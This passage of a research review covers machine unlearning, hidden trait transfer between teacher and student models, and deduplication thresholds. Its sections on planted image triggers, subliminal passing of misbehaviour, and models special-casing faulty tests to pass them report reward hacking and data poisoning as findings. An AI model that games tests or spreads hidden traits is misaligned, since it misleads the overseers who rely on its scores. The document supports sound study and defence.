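For language models, the closest equivalent of a slightly altered image is a reworded text. Yu and colleagues took 40 unsafe requests and wrote three answers to each, two that complied in different words and one that refused. They trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B on the three sets of answers in all six possible orders. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant wordings and tracked the probability of the other.

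In four of the six training orders, only the unlearned wording became less likely. In the other two, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal. The data and the unlearning method were the same each time, so the order of training determined whether forgetting extended to the equivalent answer. This may be because different orders produce different parameters, which change how much the gradients of the two wordings overlap. The researchers did not measure this, and they used only one model and 40 requests.

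They found other effects of training order in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model trained on four datasets in turn, covering general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The researchers varied when the refusals came, then made the models unlearn them. Forgetting was almost always slowest when the refusals had come last. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, gradient ascent reduced the average log probability of refusals by 5.3 to 7.9 when other datasets followed them, but by only 0.18 when they came last.

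Yu and colleagues argue that a local method therefore can't reliably match a retrained model unless it accounts for the order of training. They prove this for linear regression, where gradient ascent magnifies small differences between models. For example, if two models each have one parameter θ and a loss of (θ − y)², each ascent step multiplies the gap between them by 1 + 2η, where η is the step size. With η = 0.05, a gap of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. Two models this far apart can't both be close to the same baseline.

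Making the baseline also depend on the order of training would not help after enough steps, because the gap between the two unlearned models keeps growing while the gap between their baselines stays fixed. However, gradient ascent eventually ruins any model, so the language models' divergence within a few steps is more useful evidence. The argument does not cover methods that also use the retain set.

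### Other questions about the same fact

The most direct way to test whether unlearning removes a fact is to unlearn some questions about it and then ask others. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) ran this test on claims from scientific papers, including some that journals later retracted. They wrote up to eight questions per claim in four formats, such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank, and split them into two sets. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning one set, called the forget set. "Gradient difference" combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on retained questions.

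| Model, method and source of claims | Questions in the forget set | Other questions on the same claims | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, gradient difference, computer science | 94.2% → 58.2% | 89.2% → 88.2% | 58.8% → 56.4% |
| OLMo, gradient difference, medicine | 78.6% → 35.8% | 66.0% → 61.1% | 58.8% → 57.2% |
| OLMo, gradient difference, retracted papers | 84.6% → 44.1% | 87.9% → 54.9% | 58.8% → 56.0% |
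| Llama, NPO with a retain term, medicine | 71.9% → 26.7% | 56.5% → 15.4% | 64.8% → 47.3% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that forgetting mostly stays within the questions a method is given. The first two rows fit this conclusion well, but the third does not. When the researchers swapped the two sets of questions about retracted papers, scores on the other questions fell only from 84.6% to 78.5%, so how far forgetting spreads also depends on which questions the developer chooses.

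In the last row, the Llama model lost both sets of answers, but its general knowledge score dropped by 17 points. It may have become worse at answering these kinds of questions on any topic. But its score on retained questions about the same medical papers rose, probably because the retain term had trained it on those questions.

A developer who tests several paraphrases also has to decide how to combine the results. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) counts a fact as forgotten only if no paraphrase of the question brings it back. Averaging the results instead can hide a leak. If a model has a 10% chance of giving the forgotten answer to each of ten paraphrases, and the attempts are independent, its average score is 10%, but someone who tries all ten has a 65% chance of getting the answer at least once. The paper's evaluation also puts examples from the retain set before each question, in case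 related material leads the model to give the forgotten answer.

Even a model that fails every paraphrased question may be able to infer the answer from related facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. A model could infer the reason for the Arden closure from the two Mill Road documents in the same way.

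To test for this, Wei and colleagues ask an unlearned model about many related facts, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as possible answers. They link the facts it affirms with enough confidence into a graph, and a stronger model judges whether someone could infer the forgotten fact from that graph. Using this method, they found that existing tests tend to overestimate how much models have forgotten, and that even related facts held with low confidence can undermine unlearning.

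The judge model may overrate weak evidence for a fact it learned in training, such as that Mount Fuji is a volcano, so the researchers calibrate it against human experts. A retrained model would usually give a user the same inferences, so a model with these failures falls short of the ability standard but not necessarily the retraining standard.

### When developers find only part of the bad data

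The retraining standard is clearly wrong in some cases. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who learns that someone has tampered with the training data but can identify only some of the altered examples. The rest stay in the retain set, so a model retrained on that set still learns the error, much as it would still learn a fact from paraphrases that weren't listed for removal.

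The experiments tested two kinds of tampering on image classifiers. The first added a small patch of white pixels to 1% of the training images and gave them all the same label. The model then assigned that label to any image with the patch. The second swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs.

Retraining without the tampered images that the researchers had identified did not reduce the white-patch error until they had found at least 80% of them. On CIFAR-10, the tampering affected 500 images, so about 100 remaining images were enough to preserve the full effect. For the swapped labels, retraining helped steadily more as the researchers identified more of the images. The effect of a partial deletion therefore depends on what the model learns from the data. If it can learn a simple rule from 100 examples, it will still learn that rule after 400 others are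 deleted.

Selective Synaptic Dampening did much better than retraining at removing the error caused by the white patch. It shrinks parameters that matter far more to the forget set than to the retain set. It removed the error when the researchers had identified only 10% of the altered images, but it reduced accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by about 9 points and did not help with the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that a few parameters were exceptionally important for the white patch, while the confusion between two classes was spread over many. A fact that a model has learned from many differently worded reports might be spread out in the same way, but nobody has tested this with the method.

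*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise treats a retrained model as the wrong benchmark when corrupted data remains. A developer could use the known corrupted examples to look for the others, but Goel and colleagues warn that finding them may be impossible when the known set is small and the tampering is hard to detect.

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, avoid the search by using a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption. They briefly fine-tune the model on these, which strengthens the error, and record how the parameters change. They then subtract a multiple of that change from the original model:

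θ_new = θ − λ(θ_fine-tuned − θ).

The new examples need not come from the training data, just as the paraphrases a developer unlearns can be newly written. Both approaches depend on the substitutes resembling the examples the developer could not find.

### Damage to similar examples that should stay

The more widely unlearning spreads, the more likely it is to affect material the developer wants to keep. A method that weakens the model's memory of every paraphrase of the Arden report may also weaken its memory of reports about other bridges, since their gradients overlap with the Arden report's as well.

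Average scores can hide this damage. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the retain set into an "adjacent" part, closely related to the forget set, and a "remote" part. In one of their examples, a model sorts images into 20 broad categories, each with five subclasses, and the developer wants it to forget one subclass. The other four subclasses in that category are only 4 of the 99 that remain. If accuracy on those four fell by 25 points, average accuracy over the retain set would fall by only about one point.

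The method first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the remote examples steady. It then restores the model's performance on the adjacent examples, leaving out any part of each update that would change the average loss on the forget set or the remote examples.

In early tests, the second stage brought back some of the forgotten examples even though their average loss did not change. If two forgotten images each had a loss of 3, for example, the second stage could change the losses to 0.1 and 5.9. The average would still be 3, but the model would recognize the first image again. Cheng and colleagues solved this by penalizing changes in the whole distribution of losses, and the model kept its accuracy on the adjacent examples without relearning the forget set.

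Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues measure the damage example by example. For each of the 5,000 photographs in their forget set, they found the retained photograph of the same class with the most similar embedding. Some photographs shared a nearest neighbour, so there were 4,575 distinct neighbours. They compared the unlearned model's accuracy on these neighbours with the retrained model's.

Their baseline method resets the parameters that matter most to the forget set, then fine-tunes them on the retain set. It scores each parameter by multiplying its value by its gradient and ignoring the sign. The new method computes this score separately for the forget set (s_f) and the retain set (s_r), and ranks parameters by

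max(s_f − s_r, 0).

It therefore tends to leave alone any parameter that matters as much to the retained photographs as to the forgotten ones.

On the similar photographs, the baseline was 0.31 percentage points less accurate than the retrained model, and the best version of the new method was 0.04 points less accurate. These gaps amount to about 14 and 2 photographs, so the difference between them could be due to chance variation between training runs. The improvement was larger on test images, where the gap shrank from 2.58 points to 0.64.

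Performance also fell less on the similar photographs than on the whole retain set, where the baseline lost 0.49 points. The researchers suggest that photographs with many close neighbours are easier to relearn during the fine-tuning than unusual ones. The redundancy that lets a deleted example's influence survive may therefore also protect the similar examples that a developer wants to keep.

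## Traits that pass through data with no visible trace of them

Every filter and forget set assumes that text teaching the same thing as the text a developer wants gone also resembles it in some way. But a model can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. Suppose a developer finds that a chatbot flatters its users and deletes all its flattering answers from the training data for the next model. The chatbot's news summaries stay in because they contain no flattery. Experiments with other traits suggest that training on those summaries could still pass the habit on.

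### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarizes the main experiment. Cloud and colleagues gave a model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before a user's messages) telling it to love owls, then had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that referred to owls and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

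More serious traits can pass in the same way. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the teacher to misbehave broadly. They removed numbers with negative associations from its lists, but students trained on the remaining numbers still picked up the misbehaviour.

In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) found the effect in eight more combinations of trait and task, using a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model. The teachers wrote lists of names or minerals, answered common-sense questions and summarized news stories. Results varied a lot between animals. Students trained on news summaries chose whales almost 100% of the time if the teacher preferred whales, but a preference for giraffes did not pass through the summaries at all.

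### Why teacher and student must share a base model

The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained five models from one family on number lists from a 7-billion-parameter teacher with a preference for cats. The table shows how often each student chose cats.

| Student's parameters | Before training | After training |
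|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3 billion | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 7 billion (same model as the teacher) | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 14 billion | 1.4% | 2.1% |

They also tested whether preferences for three animals would transfer in either direction between this model and one from the OLMo family. No preference rose by more than 1.3 points. Gisler and colleagues mention another team's report of transfer between different base models, but the filtered text in that experiment still had associations with the trait.

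Cloud and colleagues explain the condition with a theorem. In simplified form, write θ₀ for the parameters that both models start from and θ₀ + Δ for the teacher's, where Δ is small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each parameter. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that change and Δ is

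Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative for any input, so copying the teacher's number lists can't move the student away from the teacher and will usually move it closer. In a model with a different base, the same parameters have different functions, so a change in the direction Δ would not produce the same trait.

The theorem gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, so the change might be too small for anyone to notice. It also does not directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt, since the two have identical parameters.

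### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a preference can pass through ordinary sentences whose meaning stays fixed. They started with 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as microscopes. A teacher model told to love a particular animal paraphrased each sentence about 15 times, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning. A neutral teacher did the same without a system prompt. The teachers and students were all copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

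A language model then scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also discarded any that contained words associated with the animal, such as "ocean", "swim" and "sonar" for dolphins. Each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and then answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times.

In a second test, the teachers paraphrased sentences that attacked their preferred animal, such as ones calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often students chose the animal when their teacher preferred it than when their teacher was neutral.

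| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences attacking the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

Students of the neutral teacher also trained on thousands of attacks on dolphins, and they chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the untrained model. The attacks had evidently not reduced the students' preference for dolphins, so the hidden preference did not have to counteract them, which makes the second column less surprising. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that contrary content might block the transfer in a task that puts more pressure on a model's opinions.

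For the dolphin and eagle data, a second language model rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. A few of the rejected ones softened an attack, for example by turning "brutal predators" into "fierce hunters". Such cases made up at most 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases, probably too few to explain the effect. However, nobody checked by hand whether the paraphrases as a whole were faithful, so subtler differences in meaning may remain.

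Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and the study covered one small model. Its confidence intervals reflect differences between questions, not between training runs, and results can vary widely from run to run. In Blank and colleagues' cat experiment, for example, six runs gave a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 86%. However, they reproduced the paraphrase effect with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a preference for tigers, which makes a fluke less likely.

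### A single direction in the model's activations

Blank and colleagues propose an explanation for how number lists can teach a love of cats. The researchers recorded the model's internal activations for many prompts, with and without the cat instruction, and averaged the difference:

v_teacher = average of (activations with the cat prompt − activations with a neutral prompt).

This gives a direction in the space of activations. They computed a second direction, v_student, from the difference between the student's activations after and before training. The two pointed in similar directions. Researchers call such a direction a steering vector, because adding it to a model's activations can steer its behaviour. Four tests examined whether these directions cause the transfer:

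| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the teacher's cat prompt with v_teacher, then train a student on the teacher's lists | The student comes to prefer cats |
| Keep the cat prompt but remove v_teacher while the teacher writes | Almost no preference passes to the student |
| Add v_student to the untrained model | The model prefers cats |
| Undo the change along v_student in the trained student | More than half of the preference disappears |

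The evidence is strongest for the teacher. In the main experiment, removing the direction from the student removed only part of the preference, but it removed over 80% when the researchers had fine-tuned the teacher to like cats instead of prompting it. Blank and colleagues accept that the direction does not explain everything.

On this account, the direction makes the teacher talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the choice of numbers. The student can predict those numbers better by learning the direction, which then makes the student choose cats when someone asks about animals.

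A further test supports this. Adding v_teacher to the untrained model reduced its average loss on the teacher's lists from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the improvement from giving the model the cat prompt. By contrast, directions from the OLMo model worsened its predictions of the Alibaba model's numbers, which would explain why the trait does not pass between the two models.

The account also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, the researchers found a correlation of 0.75 between how well the direction worked when added to the model and how strongly a student acquired the preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the direction nor training on the number lists had any effect. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account, in which small differences in the teacher's data push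 the student along a trait direction until its behaviour changes.

Whether a trait passes to the student also depends on how the developer trains it. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. When Blank and colleagues instead trained all the parameters of three models, no preference passed to the students. The effect also disappeared when they replaced Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter, with plain gradient descent.

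*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives similar reasons to doubt that the effect is general. It also notes that the effect appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them. So it is unclear how much of this transfer to expect in pretraining, which updates every parameter.

### Cheating learned from honest answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, removed every cheating answer from a set of training data and found that a model trained on the rest cheated more. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems along with tests for the solution, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so a model can pass them all only by adding a special case for it. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly.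 The experiment had three steps:

1. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant adding special cases. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and kept an honest one if there was one. A language model identified the cheating, and the researchers found two or three more cases by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt.

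On new problems of the same kind, the resulting model cheated significantly more often than the original. Cheating fell when the researchers kept the system prompt in the training examples. Training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating as training only on cheating answers with the prompt. This similarity is less striking because a model trained with the prompt may learn to cheat only when told to.

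The data in this experiment did contain visible traces of cheating. The model wrote out its reasoning before each program, and the researchers checked only the programs for cheating when they filtered the data. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model considered adding a special case to pass the test, but then it wrote a correct program. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong.

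To find out how much of the effect was subliminal, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. But every model cheated more than it did when trained on the same answers with the system prompt included. Since the examples affected models other than the one that wrote them, the visible reasoning was probably at least partly responsible. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so a subliminal signal may have added to it.

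Training on the programs without the reasoning would help separate the two causes. In a later comment on another team's work, Azarbal wrote that stricter filtering of the reasoning had reduced the transfer of misbehaviour but not ended it, and that the causes still needed to be separated. A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reversed the method by generating answers under a more innocent prompt than the one used in training, which reduced cheating.

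An ordinary filter can also miss some cheating. *Countdown-Code* reports that models learned to cheat when only 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained cheating, and that later reinforcement learning made the problem worse. A better filter could catch those examples. But Azarbal and colleagues' filter had already removed the cheating answers, so a better one would have to examine the reasoning as well.

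### What a filter could find

A paraphrase of the Arden report keeps its meaning and changes its wording, so a filter that recognizes meaning can in principle find it. If a dolphin-loving teacher and a neutral one both paraphrase the report, one might write "A cracked bearing led to the closure of the Arden bridge on 4 May" and the other "The Arden bridge closed on 4 May when a bearing cracked". Both are faithful, and neither mentions dolphins. The signal is in which acceptable wordings a teacher tends to choose over thousands of sentences.

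| What stays in the data | What a careful reader could notice | Effect on a different base model |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the Arden report | The facts of the closure | Teaches the same facts |
| Honest programs with reasoning about the tests | Cheating that the model considered but did not carry out | More cheating than if the prompt had stayed in |
| Number lists or paraphrases from an animal-loving teacher | Nothing about the animal | Little or none in the tests so far |

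Comparing whole datasets may reveal a difference but not what it means. For instance, the word "decide" appeared 29 times in the eagle-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's. Nothing about the word suggests eagles, and since the teachers paraphrased each sentence many times, a few sentences could account for the difference.

Gradients contain a trace of the trait. Texts with the same meaning can have similar gradients because of their content, but Blank and colleagues found that even number lists from the cat-loving teacher pushed the model slightly further along the cat direction than neutral lists did. A developer would need to know that direction to look for the trace. An embedding filter loose enough to match these lists to a sentence about cats would probably delete every other list of numbers too.

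### Changing the source of the data

If a trait passes only between models with the same base, a developer can avoid it by generating training data with an unrelated model. The failed transfers between models support this, at least for animal preferences. But using an unrelated model would not stop traits that are visible in the text. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, trained a small Alibaba model on mathematics answers that GPT-4.1 nano had written in French. The small model often answered English questions in French after this training, although the two models had different bases.

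Gisler and colleagues suggested recording which model wrote each text and testing that model for unwanted traits, but tested neither measure. Knowing who wrote a text may not be enough, because a biased model can also influence a dataset when it is used to select the examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores existing examples by how well they agree with a prompted teacher and keeps the best matches. The teacher's bias can then reach a student through text that the teacher did not write.

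An unrelated model could also rewrite the teacher's output, which might remove the teacher's characteristic choices, but none of these studies tested that. Yanagisawa and colleagues paraphrased only the instructions given with each problem, not the teacher's answers, and preferences often still passed to the student.

### Controlling and testing the trained model

Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success with limiting how far the student moves from its base model early in training. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

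L = L_task + λ · KL(base ‖ student),

where the KL term measures how much the student's predictions differ from the base model's. The weight λ is 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. Averaged over five models trained on mathematics answers, this cut the rise in animal preferences from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the improvement in mathematics fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. The cost was higher for one Llama model, which lost 7.3 points of its improvement. The researchers could not reliably reproduce the transfer of misbehaviour, so they don't know whether the penalty would prevent it.

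A developer can also test the finished model directly, whatever the trait's source, but the result depends on which traits the test covers and how its questions are worded. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may shift towards a trait related to the teacher's, which a test for the original trait can miss. In Egan and colleagues' reasoning tasks, few students showed the teacher's preference until the researchers asked for written reasoning in the test questions.

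Egan and colleagues developed a method for finding a trait that nobody has thought to test for. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the resulting parameter changes. A hidden trait should appear about equally in all of them, whereas useful skills should vary from task to task. The method therefore favours directions with a high mean and a low variance across the datasets. For example, a trait with strengths of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three datasets has a mean-to-variance ratio of 150. A skill with strengths of 1, 5 and 9 has a larger mean but a ratio of only 0.47.

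The researchers computed this direction from nine datasets and removed it from a model trained on a tenth dataset. This suppressed the animal preference with little harm to performance on the tasks they measured. Changing the model much further along the same direction made it mention the animal even when answering unrelated questions, which could show a developer what the trait is.

The method always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so someone still has to interpret the result. The experiments used one model. The teacher also had the same system prompt for every task, which probably made its preference unusually consistent. A habit that appears only in certain situations would be harder to find this way.

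## What each similarity threshold catches and what it costs

No similarity filter can find a trait that leaves no trace in the text. When unwanted material shares content with other texts, a developer can find more of it by lowering the similarity threshold, but the filter also deletes more text that should stay, some of which might have improved the model. Searching a large corpus also takes computing time.

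### Eight rules on the same mathematics problems

*What Should We Remove?*, by the independent researcher Esther Xin, measures this trade-off most directly. Xin compared 1,673,514 mathematics problems from sixteen open collections for reinforcement learning with the 1,949 questions in six tests. A search based on word overlap and embeddings picked out 21,796 candidates from the roughly 3.3 billion possible pairs. Two reviewers labelled 594 of these candidates without seeing the similarity scores or each other's labels. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third review settled the rest.

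A pair counted as a true match if the training problem was the same as the test question, however worded, or gave away its solution. Xin tested eight rules:

- The exact rule ignores only differences in spacing, capitals and notation.
- The word-overlap rule adds pairs with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7 or with at least half of their 13-grams in common.
- Five cosine rules add every pair at or above a threshold to whatever the word-overlap rule flags.
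- The judge rule flags exact matches and pairs that a language model has judged to be the same problem, or a broader one that includes the test question. For pairs the judge has not read, it uses strict limits, such as a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the same final answer.

The next table gives the results for 146 pairs from three collections that Xin had set aside, weighted to represent all the candidates in those collections. The last column counts removals from all sixteen collections.

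| Rule | Precision | True matches caught, per 100 | False alarms, per 100 true matches | Problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 7 | 0 | 82 |
| Word overlap | 70% | 30 | 13 | 1,021 |
| Cosine 0.98 | 70% | 30 | 13 | 1,106 |
| Cosine 0.95 | 82% | 63 | 14 | 1,491 |
| Cosine 0.90 | 67% | 88 | 44 | 2,720 |
| Cosine 0.85 | 28% | 97 | 248 | 7,701 |
| Cosine 0.80 | 16% | 99 | 522 | 16,067 |
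| Search, then judge | 98% | 98 | 2 | 1,314 |

The number of false alarms follows from the number of true matches and their share of all flagged pairs. At a threshold of 0.80, for example, the 99 true matches are only 16% of the pairs the rule flags. The rule therefore flags about 620 pairs, and about 520 of them are false alarms.

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 catches 25 more true matches but adds 30 false alarms. Lowering it further to 0.85 catches another 9 but adds about 200 false alarms, and lowering it again to 0.80 catches another 2 but adds about 270. A judge avoids this trade-off because it can detect whether a small change in wording alters the problem.

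Almost all the false alarms at the 0.95 threshold come from the word-overlap rule. The embeddings add about 33 true matches and only one false alarm. A high cosine threshold was therefore more reliable than word overlap on these three collections.

That did not hold for the other thirteen collections, where the 0.95 rule had 21% precision and produced about 148 false alarms per 100 true matches, ten times as many. The embeddings added about 13 true matches and 27 false alarms to the word-overlap results. The judge rule was much steadier, with 95% precision and 99% recall.

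If every pair the reviewers were unsure about counts as a mistake, the judge's precision drops to 94% on the three collections and 81% on the thirteen. Before looking at any labels, Xin had decided to recommend a cosine threshold only if its precision on the thirteen collections reached 90% by this strict count. The best threshold reached only 21%, so Xin recommended none. The judge rule, at 81%, would also have missed the 90% requirement.

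### Matches that the search never found

These recall figures cover only pairs that the search found. A pair became a candidate if its cosine similarity was at least 0.80 or its two texts shared enough wording. The 0.80 rule therefore flags every candidate that the embeddings found, which nearly guarantees its recall of 99%. If the search had found only half of the true matches in the collections, the judge rule's real recall would be 49%.

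Matches with very different wording are the most likely to be missing. In the Olmo 3 search by Spiesberger and colleagues, the share of pairs that were duplicates rose most steeply between similarities of 0.4 and 0.7. They suggest a practical threshold of 0.5 to 0.6. Their embedding model and definition of a duplicate differed from Xin's, so the numbers do not apply directly to Xin's search. But a search of their data that started at 0.80 would have missed many duplicates.

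Xin also checked how often the rules remove whole problems by mistake. One problem can be a false match for one test question and a true match for another, so a removal counts as false only if all of the problem's candidate pairs are false. The reviewers checked every candidate pair for 80 problems, five from each collection:

| Rule | Problems removed from the sample | Confirmed false removals | Unresolved |
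|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine 0.95 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine 0.90 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Cosine 0.85 | 25 | 19 | 1 |
| Cosine 0.80 | 59 | 52 | 2 |
| Search, then judge | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The sample shows that the 0.80 rule makes many false removals, but it is too small to show that the judge rule makes few. Even if 39% of the judge rule's removals were false, a random sample of six would contain no false removals about 5% of the time.

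The loosest rule removed less than 1% of the problems, which some developers might accept to protect a test. Xin did not train any models, so we don't know whether the removed problems would have mattered. But they are the ones most like the test questions, and are probably some of the most useful practice for that kind of mathematics.

### Same method, different numbers

Whether removing a training problem is a mistake depends on what counts as a match. Suppose a test question is to count the three-digit multiples of 11, and a training problem is to count the three-digit multiples of 13. The answers are 81 and 69, so a model that memorized the training answer would get the test question wrong. For Xin, these are different problems, and removing the training problem is a mistake.

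Spiesberger and colleagues use a broader definition, counting a training problem as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. The multiples of 13 arguably meet that definition. Some of their duplicates share only an algorithm with the test question, and Xin would probably count most of those as false matches.

The 52 false removals at the 0.80 threshold include problems with changed numbers, related problems and unrelated ones. If half of them were problems with changed numbers and we counted those as duplicates, the false-removal rate would fall from 88% to 44%. The judge rule's recall would also fall, because the rule is designed to keep variants of a test question.

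Xin's definition suits a developer who wants to stop a model from repeating learned answers, and the broader one is better for measuring how well the model handles unfamiliar kinds of problem. A developer can switch between them by changing the judge's instructions. A cosine threshold doesn't offer this choice, because changing a number in a problem may barely affect its embedding.

### Computing time

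Hashing takes so little compute that it is worth running even when MinHash would find the same exact copies. *Olmo 3* removed exact copies by hashing before it ran MinHash because this made the whole process much faster.

For MinHash, memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system that the AI company Zyphra has used on more than 30 billion documents. For each document, it stores 16 band codes of 8 bytes each on disk, or 128 bytes in total. It indexed a billion documents in about 1.75 hours. A standard in-memory index needed about 6.5 kilobytes per document and exceeded a 900-gibibyte limit after 174 million documents. PUFFER deletes any document that shares a band code with an earlier one and does not check their actual similarity, so it may delete some documents below the intended threshold.

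The 1.75 hours do not include computing the codes, which may take much longer than comparing them. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (*Institutional Books*, 2026) searched 1.39 billion paragraphs from Harvard Library books using simhash, which gives similar texts codes that differ in only a few bits. Computing the codes took 127 hours of machine time on four-core computers, while comparing them took 1.5 hours on a laptop.

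Edit distance is slower for long texts because the standard method compares every token of one text with every token of the other. Comparing two 1,000-token texts takes about a million steps, and comparing two 10,000-token texts takes about 100 million. This is why Reflection sometimes skips the check for very long documents.

Embedding takes far more computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, or about 384 GPU-hours, to embed 260 gigabytes of text. At the same speed, embedding all of Olmo 3's pretraining data instead of 1% would take about 38,000 GPU-hours, or 200 days on the same machine. Their embedding model had 8 billion parameters, and a smaller one would be faster.

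A language model judge is practical only if it reads very few pairs. Lowry-Duda and colleagues also ran a 0.6-billion-parameter language model over every paragraph to measure how predictable the text was, and it processed about 700,000 paragraphs per GPU-hour. If a judge could read pairs of mathematics problems that fast, it would need about two minutes on one GPU for Xin's 21,796 candidates and about 4,700 GPU-hours for all 3.3 billion possible pairs. A reliable judge would probably have to be larger and slower.

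Developers can reduce the cost by training smaller judges on a larger one's labels. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two open models this way, reaching 97–98% precision and 84–89% recall. But a quarter of the pairs in those tests were duplicates, and the judges wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the rest. If only one candidate pair in 100 were a duplicate, about half of the flagged pairs would be wrong at the same error rates.

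Deduplication can also save computing time during training. For *ManufactuBERT*, Armingaud and Besançon (2025) collected about 21 million web documents on manufacturing and removed about 80% of them with MinHash and SemDeDup. This reduced training time by a third, and the model did slightly better on manufacturing texts than one trained on the full collection.

### Lost text and model quality

Removing more duplicates doesn't always make a better model. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models at Tencent on versions of the same educational web corpus. They trained each model on 295 billion tokens and evaluated it on eight tests.

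| Duplicates removed | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original corpus | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| Similar documents (MinHash) | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| Similar documents, then all but one copy of each repeated passage | 0.80 trillion | 52.14 |
| Similar documents, then repeated passages found with suffix arrays | 0.94 trillion | 52.79 |
| Similar documents, then repeated passages according to length and frequency | 0.91 trillion | 52.90 |

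MinHash removed 84% of the tokens, and the score fell slightly. Keeping one copy of each passage removed the most text but scored lower than the two methods below it in the table. Chance may explain some of these small differences. Even the smallest version had more text than the models used, so the experiment does not show how running out of data would affect the models. Training on 6 trillion tokens would take about six passes through the MinHash version.

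Wang and colleagues found that passages with a great many copies are mostly menus, licences, advertisements and other templates. Passages with only a few copies include ordinary paragraphs, quotations and text from different editions. Their own method therefore keeps more copies of short, less common passages. For a passage with C copies and a length of L characters, it keeps

T = ⌈1 + (g − 1) · max(0, 1 − L/512)⌉, where g = C × 0.97^(C−1),

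and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a passage of 128 characters, the formula keeps all of 3 copies, 10 of 33, and 1 of 200. It keeps only one copy of any passage of 512 characters or more.

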